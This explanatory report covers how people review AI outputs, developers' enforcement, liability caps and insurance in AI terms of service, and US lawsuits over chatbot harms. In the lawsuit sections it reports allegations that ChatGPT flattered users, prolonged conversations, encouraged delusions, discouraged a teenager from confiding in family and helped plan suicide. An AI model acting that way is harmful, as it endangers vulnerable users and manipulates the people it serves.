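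A human reviewer needs to be competent in the particular task. In a small simulation of breast imaging decisions, doctors further along in their training were much less likely to follow wrong AI estimates, according to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. The reviewer also needs a way to check the AI's answer other than rereading it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

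People can miss an AI's errors when they have no independent information to check its answers against. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a helpful AI assistant with one that gave false answers. Participants who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video then got only about 20% of answers right but remained as confident as before. A doctor checking notes after a transcription tool has deleted the recording may be in much the same position.

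Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may protect them from its mistakes. In the kidney trial, where clinicians had to do this, only one of 69 initially correct responses became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But Everett and colleagues tried both orders and found similar accuracy, so the order alone probably doesn't determine how well people review.

The experiments provide little evidence about the authority to overrule an AI, because participants were free to reject its advice. An insurance clerk may formally have the same freedom but have to write a justification each time she overrules the software, while accepting its recommendation takes one click. If her manager also counts how many claims she closes, she has good reasons not to overrule it.

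### What developers can detect and punish

Anthropic's Safeguards Team uses automated detection and monitoring to find violations, and can warn customers or suspend or close their accounts (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The company also takes reports from users (Anthropic, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, 2026). In April 2026 it began asking some users to verify their identity (Business Today, *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude*, 2026), which can make it harder for someone to return under another name.

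Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) listed 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025, down from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024. In the latest period, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed.

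These totals include bans for breaching the usage policy and bans on accounts in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic publishes separate figures for reports of child sexual exploitation, but none for unlicensed advice or decisions made without human review, so people outside the company can't tell how many accounts, if any, it banned for those reasons.

Even a determined developer would struggle to enforce a review requirement by monitoring, because any review takes place after the model responds, in the customer's own systems. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to draft letters to patients. In one, a doctor corrects every letter, while in the other a clerk sends them unread. The developer would receive the same kind of requests from both. A classifier is much more likely to catch a request for help making a weapon, because the request itself reveals the problem.

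Developers could learn more about how customers review outputs by asking for the reviewer's qualifications, a sample of corrected outputs or the right to audit. OpenAI's exceptions and Anthropic's verification programmes already involve some checking of customers. But a hospital that uses AI to draft letters needs neither an exception nor verification, so whether anyone reads the drafts depends mostly on the hospital's own rules.

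### A hospital's policy for discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The developer's policy requires a qualified person to review certain outputs, but the hospital has to turn that requirement into instructions that staff can follow on a busy ward.

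It would first classify the task, which is more complex than summarising. Discharge summaries combine recorded facts with clinical inference and planning for after discharge, according to *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026). An account of an operation should already be in the record, but a plan to stop a blood thinner in six weeks may require a new judgment. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that reviewers found 11 cases of invented follow-up arrangements in a test of summaries from an emergency department.

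The hospital could therefore let the model draft the history but have a doctor write the plan. The history still needs review. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which could affect treatment. Both the history and the plan count as high-stakes under the hospital's policy because another doctor will act on them.

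The policy would then make the treating doctor the reviewer or, if she is away, a named colleague who has read the record. Before opening the draft, the treating doctor could list the main diagnoses, medication changes and outstanding tests from her own knowledge of the patient, which would make omissions easier to notice. If she discharges 20 patients and each draft takes 4.5 minutes to edit, she needs 90 minutes for editing alone, and the hospital has to put that time in her schedule.

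The software would keep the original draft, the signed version and the time between opening and signing. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) offers a way to judge the changes. It treats an edit as reasonable if it fits the rest of the text and either adds details that a clinician's reference summary supports or removes details that conflict with it. If the log shows that doctors change nothing, the drafts may be excellent or the doctors may not be reading them. The second explanation is more likely if most doctors sign a two-page summary in 15 seconds.

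Logs only contain the errors that doctors caught. To measure the ones they missed, the hospital could have a second clinician compare a random sample of signed summaries with the full records. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) suggests having clinicians define the key facts that a summary must contain, which helps find omissions. Omissions are often a larger problem than fabrications. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that 6.8% of AI-written summaries in a Dutch hospital scored poorly for completeness.

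Suppose the hospital checks 200 summaries. According to the log, doctors corrected serious errors in 18 drafts. The second clinician finds serious errors in six other summaries that doctors had signed. The doctors therefore caught serious errors in 18 of the 24 drafts known to have them, or 75%, and 3% of the signed summaries still contained one. The true catch rate is lower if the second clinician also missed some.

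Software could check more summaries than people can. MedFactEval's panel of language models agreed closely with seven physicians on whether summaries contained the key facts. But *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), which tests automated audits of discharge summaries, warns that gaps the software misses could create false confidence, so clinicians should review the audit results too. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends that the hospital also evaluate the doctor and the tool together, including how long they take. A tool that writes good drafts may still not be worth buying if doctors spend longer correcting them than they used to spend writing.

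The last part is a stop rule, which sets in advance when the hospital will switch the tool off. A rule that allows no errors would be unrealistic because doctors make them too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and its reviewers noted 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries and 12 in those by clinicians. The hospital should therefore audit its doctors' summaries before introducing the tool.

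If 2% of those contain a serious error, the hospital would expect about four in a sample of 200. Finding six with the tool could easily be chance, since six or more would occur about one time in five even if the error rate had not changed. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the hospital might set its limit there. It could also stop using the tool at once if a single missed error seriously harms a patient, and repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model.

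Someone on duty must be able to switch the tool off without waiting for a committee. The hospital also needs enough doctors who stay in practice at writing summaries and have time to write them. Otherwise, it will be reluctant to apply its own rule for when to stop using the tool.

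## What disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities can shift

If a hospital's checks miss a serious error and a patient is harmed, the contracts between the companies affect who finally pays. These contracts usually disclaim warranties, limit how much one party can recover from the other (a liability cap), and include indemnities, which can cover claims for injury as well as copyright infringement. These clauses can shift large losses between the parties who agreed to them, but the law limits their effect, especially when someone is injured.

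### What consumers agree to

OpenAI provides ChatGPT to Americans "as is", meaning without warranties, and has them accept that they use its output at their "sole risk". It caps its liability at the fees they paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is more. If the cap held, a free user who broke a hip following a bad exercise plan from ChatGPT could recover at most $100, and someone who had paid $20 a month for the past year could recover at most $240.

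Google (2026) also offers its services without warranties. It tells Americans not to rely on them for "medical, legal, financial or other professional advice" unless the terms for a particular service allow it. Unlike OpenAI, Google explicitly says that its liability cap does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) exclude all damages, including direct ones, and cap any that a court might still award. Anthropic also requires individual users to indemnify it, as Microsoft does for Copilot. If a user publishes a post written by Claude that falsely calls a local builder a fraud, and the builder sues both the user and Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the user to pay its legal fees. OpenAI and Google require indemnities only from businesses and organisations.

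| Terms | Most the customer can recover | Who indemnifies the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US consumers, January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Businesses and organisations only |
| Google, US users, July 2026 | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more | Businesses and organisations only |
| Anthropic, US consumers, October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Every user |
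| Microsoft Copilot, US consumers, 2025 | One month's fees, or $10 if the service is free | Every user |

Microsoft's cap comes from its general Services Agreement, which applies alongside the Copilot terms.

OpenAI also sends most disputes with American consumers to arbitration and forbids class actions, in which many people sue together. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $100 on their own. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but few are likely to know that. Google sends disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

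OpenAI's consumer terms also prohibit using output about a person for decisions that could materially affect that person, including medical and housing decisions. OpenAI's usage policy allows some of these decisions with human review, but the consumer terms include no such exception.

Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) disagreed mainly about whether such terms would work, not about their aim. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen thought OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility to users as it could. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel doubted that this would be enough in court, but suggested that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, it could countersue the user for breaking its rule on advice. Such a countersuit looks weaker since November 2026, when OpenAI narrowed the rule to people who build or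 offer AI tools.

### What businesses agree to

Business customers get slightly more protection. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". It does not warrant that output will be accurate, and it makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output. The agreement caps each side's liability at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. ConductAtlas reports that the version dated 1 January 2026, which it last captured on 21 October, keeps the 12-month cap. Microsoft and Google Cloud use similar caps in their standard business agreements.

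Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain the same cap but exempt only indemnities. Customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them. A clinic that builds a chatbot on Claude is therefore contractually required to give this warning, although experiments suggest that warnings alone do little to improve people's decisions.

The caps protect both sides, but the indemnities favour the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to pay certain intellectual property claims against their customers. OpenAI's customers promise to pay claims related to any application they build, which could include an injured patient's claim. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its policies.

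OpenAI gives its business customers more specific duties for some products. It tells clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output when deciding about a patient, and not to use the product to analyse medical images. Under its November 2026 service terms, OpenAI also makes users responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. If an agent pays the wrong invoice, the user would have to raise the error with the bank.

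### Illustration: a $3 million award

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that suggests the wrong dose, and the injured patient wins $3 million from the hospital. The hospital pays a software vendor $200,000 a year for the tool, and the vendor pays the developer $30,000 a year for the model. Each contract caps recovery at one year's fees.

The hospital pays the patient, recovers $200,000 from the vendor and bears the remaining $2.8 million. The vendor recovers $30,000 from the developer and bears $170,000. The developer bears $30,000, or 1% of the award.

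This assumes that nobody has insurance, that courts enforce both caps, that no indemnity applies, and that the hospital and the vendor each have a valid claim for at least the capped amount. The last assumption favors both of them. The contracts may exclude consequential losses (losses that follow indirectly from a breach), and the vendor could argue that the patient's award is one. To recover, the vendor must also show that the developer broke a promise. If the developer promised only that its service would match its documentation, and the documentation warns of errors, a wrong dose may not be a breach.

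If the patient sues the developer directly, the contracts' caps do not limit the claim, because the patient never agreed to them. A developer that is legally responsible for the injury could have to pay the full $3 million. It could then seek reimbursement from the vendor under an indemnity like OpenAI's, to which the cap does not apply.

| What happens | Hospital bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
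|---|---|---|---|
| Patient sues the hospital, and both capped claims succeed | $2.8 million | $170,000 | $30,000 |
| The same, but the vendor has no valid claim against the developer | $2.8 million | $200,000 | $0 |
| The same, but both contracts exclude the award as a consequential loss | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Patient wins everything from the developer, with no indemnity | $0 | $0 | $3 million |
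| Patient wins everything from the developer, and the vendor indemnifies it | $0 | $3 million | $0 |
| The same, but the vendor has only $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $2 million |

The last three rows leave out any claim the developer might have against the hospital for its share of the blame. The vendor might also resist the indemnity. California courts often refuse to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own active negligence, and Anthropic's indemnity clause excludes claims to the extent they arise from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

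There is a case for fee-based caps. A developer that earns $30,000 from a vendor can't afford to guarantee every dose given by the vendor's hospital customers, and the hospitals are better placed to check doses against patients' records. But only the developer can retrain the model, and if it can lose at most $30,000, it has little financial reason to fix a rare dosing error unless it expects patients to sue it directly.

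### What the law does not let the terms do

Under the rule of privity, the companies' contracts do not bind the patient. American and English courts apply the rule as common law. The European Union leaves the matter to its member states, and France has put the rule into Article 1199 of its Civil Code. Britain's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 makes an exception only for outsiders enforcing terms made for their benefit.

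Children can sometimes escape terms they did accept. OpenAI allows users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, and California law governs its American terms. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, so an injured 15-year-old could try to cancel the contract and its $100 cap. The outcome may depend largely on whether the parent only gave permission or signed on the child's behalf. The EU has no general rule on this either. In Germany, sections 107 and 108 of the Civil Code usually require a parent's consent, which makes the contract binding. Under English common law, contracts generally don't bind people under 18, except contracts for necessities and for work or training that benefits them.

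Adults have some protection against unfair terms. Under section 1670.5 of California's Civil Code, courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which normally means one that was unfair both in its content and in the way the company imposed it. Under Article 3(1) of the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Under Article 6, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. Section 62 of Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has much the same effect.

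*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) applied the EU test to the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people coded each service's terms, as of 6 November 2025, against 59 questions. All six companies disclaimed accuracy and made users responsible for output, and none accepted liability for it. The researchers argue that this is potentially unfair because the company chooses the training data, the model and the hidden instructions that accompany each request, while the user can only reword the request.

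That argument is strongest for errors a user could not have spotted, such as a wrong dose, and weaker when someone asks for a defamatory post and publishes it. The researchers also had no court ruling on these terms to rely on. Their finding that no company accepts liability for output may be too sweeping. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI commits to "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for losses caused by its breach of the terms. It sets a monetary cap on its liability to business users but not to European consumers, who can sue in their local courts.

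Liability for gross negligence is harder to exclude in some places than in others. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl drowned at a city-run summer camp after her mother signed a release. California's Supreme Court held that such a release generally can't cover gross negligence. OpenAI's American consumer terms make no express exception for gross negligence, but they apply only as far as the law permits. The EU has no general rule, but section 309(7) of the German Civil Code bars standard consumer terms that exclude or limit liability for gross negligence. English law has no special rule for gross negligence either, but the Consumer Rights Act subjects consumer terms to a fairness test, and section 2(2) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions of liability for negligence between businesses to be reasonable.

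The rules are strictest for bodily injury. In the United States, section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, makes a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods presumptively unconscionable. Section 18 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which courts often follow, goes further and says that a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product claim for injury from a new product. It is open to argument whether a chatbot is a "good" under the first rule or a "product" under the second.

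The annex to the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude or limit a trader's liability for a consumer's death or injury. EU product liability law separately bans contracting out of liability to injured people. In Britain, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act bars traders from excluding or restricting liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and section 2(1) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 does the same for other business contracts.

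The companies therefore write different terms for different countries. In the British edition of its *Consumer Terms of Service*, Anthropic does not limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but the American edition has no such exception. If Claude gave a woman in Leeds and a woman in Ohio the same dangerous advice about blood pressure tablets, Anthropic could cite its liability cap against the woman in Ohio, who would have to persuade a court not to apply it. The woman in Leeds would not have to overcome the cap, but she would still need to prove negligence.

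### Walters v. OpenAI

A warning can help a developer even against someone who never agreed to its terms. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT about the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT first said it couldn't open the link, but later produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money.

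Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl confirmed within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

She first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended before the date of the lawsuit. OpenAI had also warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Riehl had the real complaint to compare with the output, and he did not believe the accusation himself.

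The second was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had fallen below a reasonable standard of care, and the judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce errors. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he could not.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He acknowledged that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claim for punitive damages. OpenAI would therefore have won on this ground even if it had not warned users.

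### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give these refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund, which Air Canada refused.

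British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

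Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

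Air Canada also referred to its contract with passengers but did not give the tribunal the relevant terms, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have helped. The decision doesn't identify the chatbot's technology. It may have been an older, scripted system, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot produced its answers.

### Why both decisions can be right

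The outcomes depended on the facts and the legal claims, not on whether a chatbot can make its owner liable. Riehl had several signs that the answer was invented, checked it and did nothing with it. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, believed the answer and spent money because of it. Walters also had to prove defamation of a public figure, while Moffatt had to prove only that the airline was careless towards a customer.

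Small changes in the facts could have brought the results closer together. If a radio station had dropped Walters after reading the output, he would have had losses to claim, although he would still have had to prove fault. If Air Canada had displayed "This chatbot may give wrong information about fares" beside the answer, relying on the answer might have seemed less reasonable. But a tribunal might still expect an airline to correct information about its own refunds, because it can easily do so.

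Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging actual losses. It says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

Neither decision binds other courts, because one comes from a Georgia trial court and the other from a small-claims tribunal. A developer or deployer elsewhere can cite them only for their reasoning.

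### Insurance

Insurance could change who pays the $3 million. Many American businesses have general liability insurance, which covers injuries to outsiders, damage to their property and some claims such as defamation. Insurers often use standard wording from the data company Verisk, which introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. That last category includes defamation and some copyright claims. A second exclusion removes cover only for that category, and a third applies to separate policies covering products and completed work. Insurers decide whether to add an exclusion, so a business has to read its own policy to find out what is still covered.

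These exclusions do not distinguish between creative and safety-critical uses. The broadest would apply to a party game as well as a dosing tool. The second leaves cover for bodily injury in place, so it could take more protection from an advertising agency that makes pictures with AI than from a factory that uses a model to control machinery.

The hospital would probably claim first on its professional liability insurance, which covers malpractice and would not be changed by Verisk's general liability exclusions. But insurers are drafting exclusions for other policies too. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance that applies to almost any use of AI.

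Other insurers sell specialist cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool underperforms. The *Financial Times* reported that the policy might pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This trigger would be of little use to a hospital if its tool's accuracy had stayed at 95% but one error gave a patient a fatal dose. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard.

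An insurer has good reason to base its prices on what the AI is used for. Suppose a dosing tool and a story-writing app each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful claim in a year. If the average successful claim is $3 million for the dosing tool and $20,000 for the app, the expected annual losses are $3,000 and $20.

Specialist insurers examine what a system is for and how well it performs before they cover it. But insurers rarely publish their AI rates, so it is hard to tell how much more they charge to cover a dosing tool, or whether a developer's ban on medical use lowers the premium. An underwriter would have reason to give such a ban less weight if the developer's customers regularly ignored it.

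## United States lawsuits over harm from uses the terms forbid

A developer's terms mostly bind the people who accepted them but can still affect a lawsuit over an injury. The developer may argue that the user ignored a warning or broke a rule, and the injured person may answer that the rule proves the developer knew about the danger. American courts have barely begun to rule on these arguments. Most cases are at an early stage, so most of the factual claims are still unproven.

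### How a restriction enters an injury case

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a herbal supplement with his blood thinner. It tells him he can, and he is later hospitalized with internal bleeding. Under the developer's terms, users must not treat output as a substitute for professional advice. He sues in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, and claims that the chatbot is a defective product.

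California courts use two tests for a defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails the consumer expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as a chatbot that looks up drug interactions in a database before it answers.

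The developer would first present its restriction as a warning. A warning may lower consumers' expectations, although advertising that invites health questions may raise them again. A warning also reduces the risk, but only if people follow it. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. The man's lawyers could therefore cite the experiments in which disclaimers barely changed people's decisions.

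He could also claim that the developer failed to warn him adequately. He would have to show that the developer knew or could have known of the risk, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to his injury. He would learn little about drug interactions from a statement that output may be wrong. But if he admits he never reads warnings, a clearer one in the same place would probably not have helped him.

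In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning a knowledgeable buyer, if it actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to warn others. A developer could argue that its usage policy warns a hospital and that it relies on the hospital to pass the warning on. The argument would be weaker if the developer knew that hospitals were ignoring the policy.

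Misuse is a separate defence. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Breaking the terms is not enough by itself to meet this test. OpenAI, for example, would have difficulty showing that the man's question was extraordinary, because so many people ask ChatGPT about their health.

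An injured user's misuse may reduce the award even if the developer could have foreseen it, because California juries divide responsibility between the parties. If a jury sets the damages at $1 million and puts 30% of the blame on the user, the award falls to $700,000. The jury might blame the user more if the warning appeared beside the answer than if it appeared only in terms the user had never opened.

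The man's lawyers can also use the restriction. A company that tells people not to rely on its chatbot for medical advice evidently expected that some would. This helps show that the harm was foreseeable, but it does not prove that the chatbot was defective. A company that warns customers about a kitchen knife's sharp edge has also foreseen that people will cut themselves, but the knife may have no defect.

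### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree that ChatGPT is a service, injured people will have to prove negligence instead.

*Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows why it is difficult to decide whether a chatbot's answer is a product. Two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopaedia and eating wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because the ideas and expression in a book are not a product. The court treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them much as they use a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. A chatbot's answer about a mushroom reads like an encyclopaedia entry,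 but a forager may use it more as a pilot uses a chart.

Courts have also disagreed about product liability claims against social media platforms. In October 2023 the judge overseeing California's coordinated cases rejected those claims but let the negligence claims continue, as she recounts in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A federal judge handling similar suits looked at the platforms' individual features instead and allowed some product liability claims. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes this split as part of the background to the ChatGPT cases.

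Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided in the Character.AI case. The *National Law Review* article on OpenAI's filings reports that she found that the chatbot is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open when the case settled. Her order partly supports both readings, because she treated the app as a product for only some of the alleged defects.

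Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service also affects how much OpenAI's terms can protect it. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a case about ski bindings, a California appeals court held that a customer's signed release did not bar a strict product liability claim. But releases can cover ordinary negligence in many settings, so a clause making people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" may protect OpenAI more if ChatGPT is a service.

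### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed by a Facebook post can usually sue its author but not Facebook. But a company counts as a provider of the information if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing it.

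A chatbot generates new text, so its developer seems at least partly responsible for that text. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act would not protect AI-generated content. A developer could reply that the output comes from other people's writing and the user's prompt. That argument is reasonable if the chatbot accurately quotes a web page, but weak if it invents a dose.

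Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a chatbot's design. According to Mondaq, they argue that the law does not cover human-like behaviour, persistent memory or features that keep people talking. This approach has worked against social media companies. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again refused to apply Section 230 and sent three cases to trial.

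The comparison probably favours people suing chatbot developers, because social media companies mainly carry posts their users wrote. But no appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to text from a generative model.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it discouraged him from talking to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations.

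OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Carrier Management, an insurance news outlet. OpenAI argued that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted.

OpenAI also blamed misuse, arguing that Adam had broken three of its terms. These required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI cited the clause in which users agree to use the service at their sole risk and not to treat output as their only source of truth, and it claimed immunity under Section 230.

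The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In an amended complaint of October 2025, the family alleges that OpenAI had earlier weakened its instructions to the model so that the model would continue conversations about suicide instead of refusing them.

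OpenAI's argument about causation could matter most at trial. If the jury concludes that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT, the family loses regardless of what the terms said. The misuse defence looks harder to win, because a company that prohibits using its chatbot for self-harm has foreseen that someone may try it. OpenAI would therefore struggle to show that Adam's use was too unusual to predict.

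The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI had built in a safeguard that often worked. But if ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, the family can ask why it kept talking to him the same way.

No court has yet accepted or rejected any of these defences. A defendant's answer lists every argument the defendant may want to use later, and lawyers often include some they do not expect to need.

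### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Raine is now one of a large group of suits. In November 2025 seven other plaintiffs or groups of relatives asked California's courts to manage their cases together. They allege in their petition that OpenAI failed to warn people about design defects in ChatGPT, including a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like show of empathy, a tendency to agree with users, and constant efforts to prolong conversations.

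The petition covers eight cases, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which warns that such a document is partisan. Five of the cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four include claims of negligence per se, which use the breach of a statute to prove carelessness. The petition cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide, presumably to support these claims.

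Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists 12 cases because others had joined by then. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a new judge took over, and during the pause OpenAI could not argue that the complaints failed to state valid claims. He named the group the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the name does not mean he considered ChatGPT a product.

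By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There appears to be no ruling yet in these cases on a central question, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

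In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, including one in which it represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas he had not asked about.

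Mathias's father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family also alleges that when he later talked about suicide, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

In the early part of this account, a schoolboy discusses a Roman emperor with a chatbot. This is much as OpenAI intends the chatbot to be used, so a misuse defence does not fit that part. If the family can prove that the conversation itself made him worse, OpenAI would have to show when ordinary use became forbidden use and that the boy was responsible for the change.

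### Two suits over the same deaths

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him.

The suit for Adams's estate is in state court and is part of the coordinated group. The suit for Soelberg's estate is in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because it was so similar to the state one.

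Seeborg refused to halt the federal case on 13 April 2026. He wrote that there was "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the federal and state cases could run side by side, which is how Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes the ruling. Some headlines made it sound like a defeat for OpenAI on the merits.

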